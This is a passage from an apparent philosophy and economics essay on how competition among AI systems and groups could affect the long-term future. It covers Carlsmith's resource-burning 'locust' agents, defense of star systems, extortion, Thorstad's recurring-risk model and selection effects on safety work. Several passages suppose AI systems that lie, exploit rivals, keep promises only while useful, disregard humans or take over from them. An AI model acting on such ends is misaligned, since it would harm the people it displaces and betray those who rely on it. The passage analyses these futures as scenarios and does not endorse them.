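Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, a locust might burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next one. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy could not do the same without destroying what it came for. Such an agent could agree with the paperclip maker that neither would waste galaxies in a race, but a locust would refuse because it wants to burn them.

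A small advantage in growth can become decisive if the contest lasts long enough. Suppose that agents with good values start with 99% of all resources and locusts with 1%, but the locusts' resources grow faster by one percentage point a year. After t years, the ratio of the good agents' resources to the locusts' is 99 × e^(−0.01t). The good agents still hold 97% of the total after a century, but only half after about 460 years and less than 0.5% after a thousand.

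Less exotic rivals could have an advantage too. Carlsmith mentions agents that are willing to lie or exploit others, that have no fragile humans to protect, or that spend less time thinking about whether their actions are right. An AI that cares little what its successors value also has an advantage, because it can expand without first checking that every copy and colony is perfectly loyal. Such expansion can still pass on some of the founder's values, though not reliably the ones it cares about most. Britain, for example, lost control of its American colonies, but they spread its language and much of its law across a continent.

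Carlsmith admits that his argument is slightly unfair, because he can pick whichever rival would do best against good values. Nobody has to create a locust, and competition may never produce one. But he also thinks there is gradual pressure in that direction, since any agent that comes to value power for its own sake gains a slight advantage. Preventing this would mean forbidding some kinds of agents or limiting how much they can grow. He finds such control frightening, but concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of it.

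### Who could defend a star system?

Locusts can take over only if they can seize what others already hold. If space favors defenders, those with good values can keep whatever they settle. In the example above, if all territory were claimed after a century and every owner could defend it, those with good values would keep their 97% forever.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems appear easier to defend than to attack. An attacker has to cross enormous distances, and a defender could surround its system with dust that would almost certainly destroy any ship arriving near the speed of light. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defense has the advantage at about 80%, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would therefore lose about 20% of the value of the future. Carlsmith is surprised that anyone is confident about how wars between star systems would go. Nobody has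 fought one, and attackers might have weapons nobody has thought of.

Even a perfect defense would protect only territory that someone had already claimed, so it would make claiming territory first more important. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes, about one for every galaxy within reach, to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. If one group stopped to reflect for a century, a hastier group might launch first. Agreements on space made before such launches become possible could reduce the reward for haste, and they would be easier to reach while nobody knew who would be ahead.

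Defense also does not help against a danger that a small group could spread everywhere. Another comment on the talk gives the example of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would destroy everything it reached. If anyone could trigger it, every settlement in range would have to trust or police all the others, so they would need to coordinate even if defense were otherwise much easier than attack.

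### Can competition create good values?

Competition does not always reduce variety. Plankton compete fiercely for light and nutrients in much the same water, yet many species coexist. When one species becomes common, others gain more by evolving to eat it, infect it or exploit its weaknesses, so its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. The same effect could keep a single kind of AI from taking over, because the most successful kind would have the most rivals looking for ways to beat it.

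Cooperation can also be a winning strategy. People who helped one another could defeat people who fought alone, and humans evolved affection, guilt and a sense of fairness, which made helping easier. Rules such as "do not steal" save people from working out when theft would benefit them. Liberal societies became powerful partly because people who disagreed about religion could still trade and work together. If harsh competition produced all this among humans, it might do so again among AI systems. They may find cooperation easier than people do, since they could inspect one another's workings or cooperate with copies of themselves.

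The weakness of this argument is that cooperation tends to exclude those who have nothing to offer. Humans cooperate on a huge scale, yet according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms. AI systems could treat one another fairly and still treat humans no better than people treat chickens. Carlsmith makes a similar point about markets, which serve whoever can pay. An AI that wanted staples could trade profitably with one that wanted paperclips, and neither would have any reason to produce what humans enjoy.

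A capable AI could also cooperate as a friend would without caring about its partners. People keep promises partly because they feel loyal, and partly because they cannot calculate every consequence of breaking one. An AI that could calculate well enough might keep a promise only as long as it was useful. Corporations already sign contracts and protect their reputations, but few people would value a world with corporations but no one to benefit from them.

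Some valuable things may survive because intelligence depends on them. Carlsmith thinks consciousness might be one, if every mind that understands itself and its surroundings well enough is conscious. Even locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and defeat rivals, so their world might be full of conscious beings that learn and discover. He is less hopeful about beauty, and about kindness to the weak, which brings little competitive benefit. No theory of consciousness is secure enough for us to know whether competition would preserve it, and much of the value of an evolutionary future may depend on whether it would.

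Removing competition would not guarantee good values either. Without competitive pressure, a population's values can drift in any direction, and most directions are not improvements. With or without competition, the outcome depends on where the process starts and what it rewards.

### Hanson's case for an unchosen future

Hanson is much less troubled by such a future than Bostrom or Alexander. The ems in his book earn little more than it costs to run them, and they work most of the time. But they never have to be hungry or ill, and they can live in beautiful virtual surroundings. They are copies of people who are unusually good at their jobs, and they still have friends, jokes and love affairs. Since there could be trillions of them, total happiness might far exceed today's even if each life were only moderately good.

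Hanson also points out that values have always changed. Medieval farmers would probably find modern attitudes to religion, sex and family shocking, but few people now wish those farmers could have forbidden them. He thinks we should be tolerant of our descendants, including artificial ones. On this view, people who call an evolutionary future a catastrophe may object only because it is unfamiliar.

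Critics doubt that ems would live so well. Caplan argued in a 2016 review that their owners would select and copy the most docile minds, so that ems would be little better than slaves. Alexander objected in his own review that competition would not keep human minds whole. Employers could delete any parts that did not help with work, as Bostrom feared, until nothing was left that could be happy. Hanson expects the age of ems to last perhaps only a year or two of ordinary time before something else replaces it. Even if he is right about ems, their happiness is weak evidence of what competition would produce over millions of years.

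The argument from history is also weaker than it looks. People today approve of modern values because they grew up with them, and they would probably have approved of other values if history had gone differently. Tolerance makes sense if our descendants can enjoy their lives in ways we don't understand, but not if they have no experiences at all, because then there would be nobody to tolerate.

### Agreement and trade

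Competition would do less harm if most people came to want the same good future, but Forethought doubts that they will. People agree about health and wealth today largely because both are useful for almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who wants people's desires to be fulfilled may aim for completely different kinds of life. AI advisers could correct factual mistakes, but people who start from different values could still reach different conclusions.

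Philosophical progress might not solve this. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there are none, it is unclear why different people would reach the same conclusions by reflecting. Wealth may not make people generous enough either. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes and give away about $50 billion, or 6%.

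Competition could favor generous people if they were more patient. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year. One spends four-fifths of its income, so its wealth grows by 1% a year. The other spends one-fifth, so its wealth grows by 4%. After a century the second group is almost 19 times as rich as the first. People who want to help future generations have a reason to save, so they could gain influence over time. But people with selfish long-term goals, such as building statues of themselves across the galaxy, can be just as patient. Slow growth also brings little influence if people make the most important decisions soon.

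Forethought is more hopeful about trade between groups that still disagree. One group might care mainly about a pleasant human civilization in our galaxy, while a smaller group wants as many happy minds as possible and does not mind where they live. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second could take every other galaxy, and each would get almost everything it wanted. Groups could also share resources. For example, if one valued bliss and another valued wisdom, they might create beings that had both.

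Trade achieves less when both sides want all the resources for incompatible purposes, like two religions that want to fill the universe with temples to different gods. It also requires the people with the best values to have something to offer, and competition may already have left them with nothing. No offer would persuade a locust to leave resources unused, because it only wants to burn them.

Threats could undo much of the benefit. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Bob ends up worse off whether he gives in or refuses. Even rare threats could do great harm if suffering counts for much more than happiness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of all resources go to carrying out threats, the other 99% go to happiness, and suffering is 50 times as bad as the same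 amount of happiness is good. The value of the future is then 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, about half what it would have been without threats.

Extortion also puts groups with good values at a disadvantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a reckless group can credibly threaten to destroy many lives, including its own members', while a group that values those lives cannot. Better technology for binding promises would help honest traders but would presumably also make threats more believable. Someone would have to enforce a ban on threats, and Forethought is unsure whether all sides would accept a legal system that did so reliably. Trade can therefore replace a world government only if groups can agree on some other way to stop extortion.

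### How much do good values cost?

Much of this disagreement is about how much, and for how long, good values put the people who hold them at a disadvantage. Some values are only a small disadvantage because people can postpone acting on them. Someone who wants to fill a galaxy with music can first do whatever is necessary to secure the galaxy. Other values limit what people can do while they are competing. A group that refuses to torture, or to create workers who suffer, can't put off those refusals until it has won. The strategy-stealing assumption is plausible for the first kind of value and doubtful for the second.

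Protecting ordinary humans also has a continuing cost, but it may be small. Suppose that AI has made the world economy worth $1 quintillion a year, about ten thousand times its present size. Giving ten billion people $100,000 each a year would take $1 quadrillion, or 0.1% of output. If everything else went into growth, a society that would otherwise grow by 10% a year would grow by 9.99%. Its size relative to a rival that supported nobody would take nearly 7,000 years to halve. A society could therefore afford this support unless the competition lasted for many thousands of years.

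Keeping people in control could cost far more than keeping them well off. A society whose people approved every major decision might grow half as fast as its rival. If the two started at equal size and the rival grew 10% a year, the slower society would be half its rival's size in about 14 years. Competition could therefore take away people's power long before it made supporting them too costly. They might live comfortably for a long time, but they would depend on the goodwill of whoever had replaced them in power.

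People who expect competition to erode value must assume that good values put their holders at a real disadvantage that they cannot postpone, that competition lasts long enough for the disadvantage to add up, and that rivals without those values actually appear. For competition to create good values again, kindness and consciousness must help AI systems win, as they may have helped humans, and the kindness must extend to those too weak to return it. Hanson's hope for competition requires less, because he can accept the loss of many human values as long as the winners have lives worth living. For trade to work, people with good values must still own a share of the world when the bargaining starts and be safe from theft and extortion.

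History is little help in choosing between these assumptions. Liberal democracies have done well for about a century, but Carlsmith warns that this is a small sample of possible political systems. It also comes entirely from a period when a country needed educated, willing workers to be strong. The early years of advanced AI could matter most, because a rule that protects people puts its supporters at the least disadvantage before any rival has grown large by ignoring it.

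## How much is it worth to avert a catastrophe in a competitive world?

What safety is worth, and how much people should give up for it, depends on both the chance of survival (S) and the value of a surviving world (F).

### Estimates of survival and flourishing

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) puts S, the probability that we survive, above 80% and F, the expected value of the future if we do, below 10% of the best feasible future. If S is 80% and F is 10%, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best feasible. Removing all risk of existential catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

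With these figures, changing F by one percentage point matters as much as changing S by eight. A modest effect of competition on the quality of the future could therefore outweigh a large effect on the chance of catastrophe, in either direction.

The estimates are personal judgments, and the result depends heavily on them. Forethought treats anything from S = 0.65 and F = 0.5 to S = 0.99 and F = 0.01 as reasonable. Across that range, perfecting the future would do between 1.9 and 9,801 times as much good as removing the risk. Nobody can do either completely, so the comparison also depends on how much a given effort achieves on each. Forethought guesses that work on F gets 10 to 100 times less attention than work on S but is 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. It concludes that the two deserve roughly similar priority.

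Some catastrophes would also destroy less than the whole value of the future. Forethought thinks that if humans alone died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not build a civilization eventually. It gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. A pandemic that killed every human might leave much of the future's value for others to create. An AI takeover could be worse, because AI that spread through space could displace these other civilizations.

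### Is a great future a narrow target?

MacAskill's low figure for F depends on the claim that few futures come close to the best. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) begins its case for this claim with history. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. People still disagree about today's great wrongs. Some point to factory farming, others to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases, and others to more than 70 million abortions a year. If any of these views is right, a rich society can lose much of its value without most of its members noticing.

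The same could happen in a far better world. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and little animal suffering. Its citizens might still own digital minds that deserve rights. They might pursue only bliss when friendship and understanding also matter, or pursue those and neglect bliss. They might stay in one solar system when a galaxy could hold billions of times as many good lives.

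Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest thinking of a future's value as the product of many factors, so that a serious failure on one can make the whole future worth little. If there are ten factors and a society achieves 80% on each, its future is worth 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of the best. If the factors add up instead, the same future is worth 80% of the best. Multiplying makes sense for some factors, such as the number of people and how well each one lives, but less for others, such as the treatment of digital minds, since mistreating them would not erase everyone else's happiness.

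Moorhouse and MacAskill's measure of value also gives a reason to doubt the low estimate. A future is worth 10% of the best if it is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Most people would not trade a common-sense utopia for that gamble, which suggests they value the utopia at much more than 10%. They might be right if value has an upper limit that a large, happy civilization almost reaches. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit their view is not intuitively obvious, but they find it surprisingly hard to construct a plausible moral theory that is easy to satisfy, with or without an upper limit. Someone who trusts intuitions about gambles more than moral theories could reasonably put F far above 10%.

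Others could put it below zero. A civilization that spread suffering could be worse than none, but a product of positive factors can never be negative. MacAskill estimates that suffering deserves about 4 to 10 times as much weight as comparable happiness. Suppose a civilization devotes 90% of its resources to happy lives and 10% to miserable ones. Its future is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 if the weight is 4, but 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, which is worse than extinction, if the weight is 10. MacAskill expects missed opportunities to be more common than deliberate or careless harm, so he concentrates on improving good futures, though he accepts that preventing vast suffering could be the top priority.

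### How much value is safety worth?

Suppose an agreement to end a race raises S from 0.8 to 0.9 but makes the surviving world worse, perhaps by giving one authority too much power. The agreement is worthwhile if it increases S × F, which it does as long as F falls by less than about 11% (1 − 0.8/0.9). With MacAskill's figures, F could fall from 0.1 to about 0.089.

In general, the largest acceptable loss is 1 − (old S / new S). This formula does not contain F, so people who reject MacAskill's 10% can still use it, as long as they think F is positive. The acceptable loss depends on how dangerous the world already is. Raising S from 0.5 to 0.6 justifies a loss of up to 17%, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 justifies only 1%.

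Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses a similar calculation to argue against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In its example, a strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would permanently reduce the value of civilization by 5%. Following Maxipok would mean choosing this government, even though the expected value would fall from 0.99 to 0.95.

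Maxipok would be a good rule if nearly every future were either almost worthless or almost as good as possible, because survival would be all that mattered. Bostrom has suggested that many good civilizations would gradually approach the best course. Forethought replies that a permanent dictator could create a society of almost any quality, depending on what he wanted. Groups with different values might also divide the world's resources between them, and each would use its share differently. Continued competition makes this mixed result more likely, so Maxipok is a particularly poor guide to a competitive world.

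### If the danger keeps coming back

These calculations treat the risk after this century as fixed. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that this later risk largely determines how much it is worth to prevent a catastrophe now. In his simplest model, humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and each century it survives has the same value, v. The expected value of the future is

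v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, only four times as much as one century. If the risk is 1%, the future is worth 99v.

Now suppose people remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving is worth v/r, counting both this century and the future after it, so the gain is fr × v/r, or fv. Halving this century's risk adds half a century's worth of value, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A higher risk in every century means that the same fraction removes more risk now, but it also shortens the expected future, and the two effects cancel.

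A lasting race could make the world resemble this model. If rivals keep cutting corners to build more powerful systems, the world will face a new danger after each one it survives. Suppose a safety measure cuts this century's risk from 20% to 10%. If every later century also carries a 20% risk, the measure adds 0.5v. If the risk falls to 1% from the next century onwards, it adds 10v, because the future it protects is 20 times as valuable.

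Ending the rivalry could be worth more than either. If coordination cut the risk in every century from 20% to 2%, the future would be worth 49v instead of 4v, a gain of 45v. The same cut in this century alone would add only 0.9v. Thorstad doubts that anything people do today could lower the risk for so long, since institutions rarely last more than a few centuries.

Thorstad's conclusion is weaker if later centuries are more valuable than this one. If value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century is worth 100v, removing a tenth of a 20% risk adds 4.5v. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might if people settled space in every direction, the same reduction adds 60.5v. Exponential growth of 25% per century, or about 0.2% a year, would make the total expected value infinite at a risk of 20%. Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible, and the fact that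 resources are finite supports his view. But he agrees that growth makes safety more valuable, and this effect is largest when the risk is low.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) uses an economic model of families who care about their descendants. It finds that a higher risk of extinction leads people to spend less on preventing it, because they become more impatient when investments in the distant future are less likely to pay off. The paper recommends binding international agreements, including coordination on AI safety, to counteract this. A race that raises the risk of extinction could therefore make the public less willing to pay to end the race.

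### What could end the danger?

Many people who think the present risk is high also think it is temporary. They believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, and will be much safer if it gets through. The table gives Thorstad's figures for removing a tenth of this century's risk, if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
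|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

If the danger never ended, the same measure would add 0.1v. Safety work is therefore extremely valuable only if the danger ends soon and the world is very safe afterwards. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

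Thorstad considers three ways the danger could end. Humanity might become wiser and more united, but he calculates that uniting large countries would make them care at most 20 times as much about extinction, because each already contains at least 5% of the world's people. Richer societies might buy more safety, as Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts. Thorstad objects that new technology creates most of the danger, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it. People might settle other planets, which would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but he doubts that a few colonists on Mars could escape a superintelligence that had taken over Earth.

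Thorstad leaves out the possibility that matters most here, that AI itself could end the danger. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, points out that superintelligence may pose a risk during the transition to it rather than one that returns every century. A benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its competitors might also remove other threats. The essay gives 5% or 10% as a reasonable chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

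Even a small chance that the risk will eventually fall makes a large difference to the value of reducing it now. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.1% per century after two centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 0.9 × 0.1v + 0.1 × 16v, or about 1.7v, which is 17 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. With a 1% chance, it is still worth about 0.26v. Chappell (2025) argues more generally in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that a 1% chance that the stakes are enormous is enough to make them enormous in expectation.

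In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad answers that nobody is entitled to assume the 1% figure without an argument. The most optimistic estimates assume that the risk is very high now, will fall within a few centuries, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and will then stay low for perhaps a billion years. He thinks the chance that all four are true could be tiny. Chappell replied that Thorstad was treating his own starting assumptions as the default and was too confident that advanced AI could not make the world much safer.

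Thorstad is right that the four claims need evidence. But they are less independent than they appear in his list, because whatever made the risk fall quickly might also keep it low. For example, an AI system that enforced a ban on dangerous weapons could do so indefinitely. More modest claims also need less evidence. The risk only has to fall to 1% after two centuries for safety work to be worth 16 times as much as it would be if the danger were permanent.

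The same considerations affect how much value people should give up for coordination. The 11% limit assumes that the agreement changes only this century's risk. If it permanently cut the risk from 20% to 1% per century, the future would last longer and its expected value would rise from 4v to 99v, so the agreement would be worthwhile even if every century lost up to 96% of its value. If the agreement collapsed after five centuries and the danger returned, but the damage to people's values remained, the largest acceptable loss would be 54%. Forethought's world government looks bad partly because the example counts only one century of bioterrorism. But a government that had to last forever would also have more time to decay or become a tyranny.

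### Which worlds does a safety measure save?

Trammell made a different objection in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018), that preventing a catastrophe is evidence about the kind of world being saved. Suppose nobody knows whether humans will eventually become peaceful or will always be prone to war. An asteroid would threaten both kinds of world equally, so deflecting it saves an average future. Preventing nuclear war mostly saves worlds where people are prone to war, whose futures may be worse than average.

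This matters for AI if racing makes catastrophe more likely and also affects what comes afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers race in half of all possible worlds and coordinate in the other half. The risk of catastrophe is 40% in the racing worlds and 10% in the coordinated ones. F is 0.1 for racing worlds and 0.3 for coordinated ones.

| | Racing worlds | Coordinated worlds |
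|---|---|---|
| Share of all worlds that survive anyway | 30% | 45% |
| Share of all worlds that suffer a catastrophe | 20% | 5% |

Racing worlds make up 30/75, or 40%, of the surviving worlds, so the average surviving world is worth 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.22. If a safety measure prevents the same proportion of catastrophes in both kinds of world, 20/25, or 80%, of the worlds it rescues are racing worlds, so the average rescued world is worth 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14. Using the average surviving world to value the measure would therefore overestimate its benefit by more than half.

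If the values of F are reversed, with 0.3 for racing worlds and 0.1 for coordinated ones, the average surviving world is worth 0.18 and the average rescued world 0.26. Someone who thinks that rivalry protects freedom should therefore care more about making a race safe than a simple estimate of F would suggest.

Forethought gives a more extreme example. Badly run worlds face a 38% risk and have an F of 1%, while well-run worlds face a 2% risk and have an F of 19%. F averages 10% across the two kinds of world, but only 1.9% across the rescued ones. Forethought also describes how the effect could be reversed. If the same hardware can produce much more intelligence than anyone realizes, AI will advance faster and be harder to control, but a surviving civilization will also be able to do more with its resources. Forethought thinks the first effect is probably stronger, but says this is debatable.

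Because of selection, safety work could even be harmful when the average surviving world has a good future, since the worlds it rescues may be worse than average. If F is −0.1 for racing worlds and 0.3 for coordinated ones, the average survivor is worth 0.14 but the average rescued world is worth −0.02. This is a reason to try to improve such worlds as well as save them, but a poor reason to let people die, because the figures are guesses and most moral views hold that people alive now have a claim to protection, whatever their descendants might do.

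The argument is also weaker if a race is weak evidence about a society's future. Some readers of Trammell's essay objected that catastrophes can be accidents, and that people behave differently when their circumstances change. Two developers might race only because they happen to be a few months apart, and their rivalry might end long before anyone decides how to use the galaxy. F would then be much the same in both kinds of world, and so would the value of rescuing them.

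### Preventing catastrophe, ending competition or changing its terms

There are three ways to improve a racing world: make AI safer without changing the rivalry, replace the rivalry with coordination, or keep the rivalry but change its rules. The next table uses the same invented worlds. Without any change, a racing world is worth 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 if racing makes the future worse, and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 if it makes the future better. Suppose that safety work halves the risk to 20%, and that better rules lower it to 25% and raise F by 0.05.

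| Change to a racing world | Gain if racing worlds have the lower F | Gain if they have the higher F |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work alone | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Coordination in place of racing | 0.21 | −0.09 |
| Better rules for competition | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Coordination does the most good if competition would spoil the future, but does harm if competition would improve it. Better rules and safety work help in both cases. With these numbers, coordination is better than doing nothing if there is at least a 30% chance that racing worlds have the lower F, but better than improved rules only if that chance is above about 52%. The comparison ignores cost and difficulty, and a small change to the assumed benefit of the rules would move the 52% threshold. But it shows why someone unsure how competition affects F should be more cautious about abolishing competition than about making it safer.

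Better rules could include liability for harm to outsiders, common safety tests and limits on how much power the winner can gain. They could also protect things that competition would otherwise erode. Forethought suggests having important treaties expire unless governments renew them, temporarily banning claims to resources in space, and preventing any single country or company from dominating AGI. These measures leave later generations free to correct mistakes, so people can support them without agreeing on what the best future would be.

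The case for coordination is stronger if the danger recurs. Safety work that protects a competitive world for one century may have to be repeated in the next, while an arrangement that permanently ends the danger protects later centuries too. Whether that justifies a loss of freedom or variety depends on how long the danger would last without the arrangement and how long the arrangement would last, both of which are guesses.

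Agreements to prevent catastrophe are easier to reach than agreements about what the long-term future should look like. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* notes that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. Rivals can therefore work on safety first, even while they disagree about nearly everything else.

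### If only people now alive count

Someone who cares only about people now alive can ignore most of these complications. Thorstad's argument hardly affects them, because they don't count the later centuries that recurring danger would destroy. He accepts that some safety measures may be worthwhile for the present generation alone. Forethought calculates that, at the value American agencies put on a life, the United States should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance that everyone in the country dies.

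The selection effect is also much smaller for people now alive. They might live almost as well in a racing world as in a coordinated one, since competition could take generations to erode what they value. If a surviving racing world is worth 0.9 to them and a coordinated one 1.0, the average surviving world is worth 0.96 and the average rescued world 0.92. Selection then reduces the benefit of safety work by about 4%, compared with 36% in the earlier example.

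Disasters that humanity would survive should matter more to a policymaker who counts only current lives than to someone who also counts future lives. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* compares these two views. For the policymaker, an event that kills a quarter of the world's population destroys a quarter of all value. For someone who also counts future lives, it destroys only a tiny fraction if the population later recovers. A race that makes engineered pandemics or wars more likely can therefore be terrible for the present generation even if it never threatens human survival.

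People alive today would be affected by a change in competition mainly through what it does in their own lifetimes. A seizure of power could ruin their lives, so they have reason to want several developers that can check one another. They would gain little from protecting human values against rivals in distant galaxies, and during a long slowdown the old and the sick could die before receiving treatments that they would otherwise have lived to get. The break-even formula still applies to them, but F now means how long and how well they can expect to live if no catastrophe happens. An agreement that raised their chance of survival from 80% to 90% would be worth up to 11% of F.
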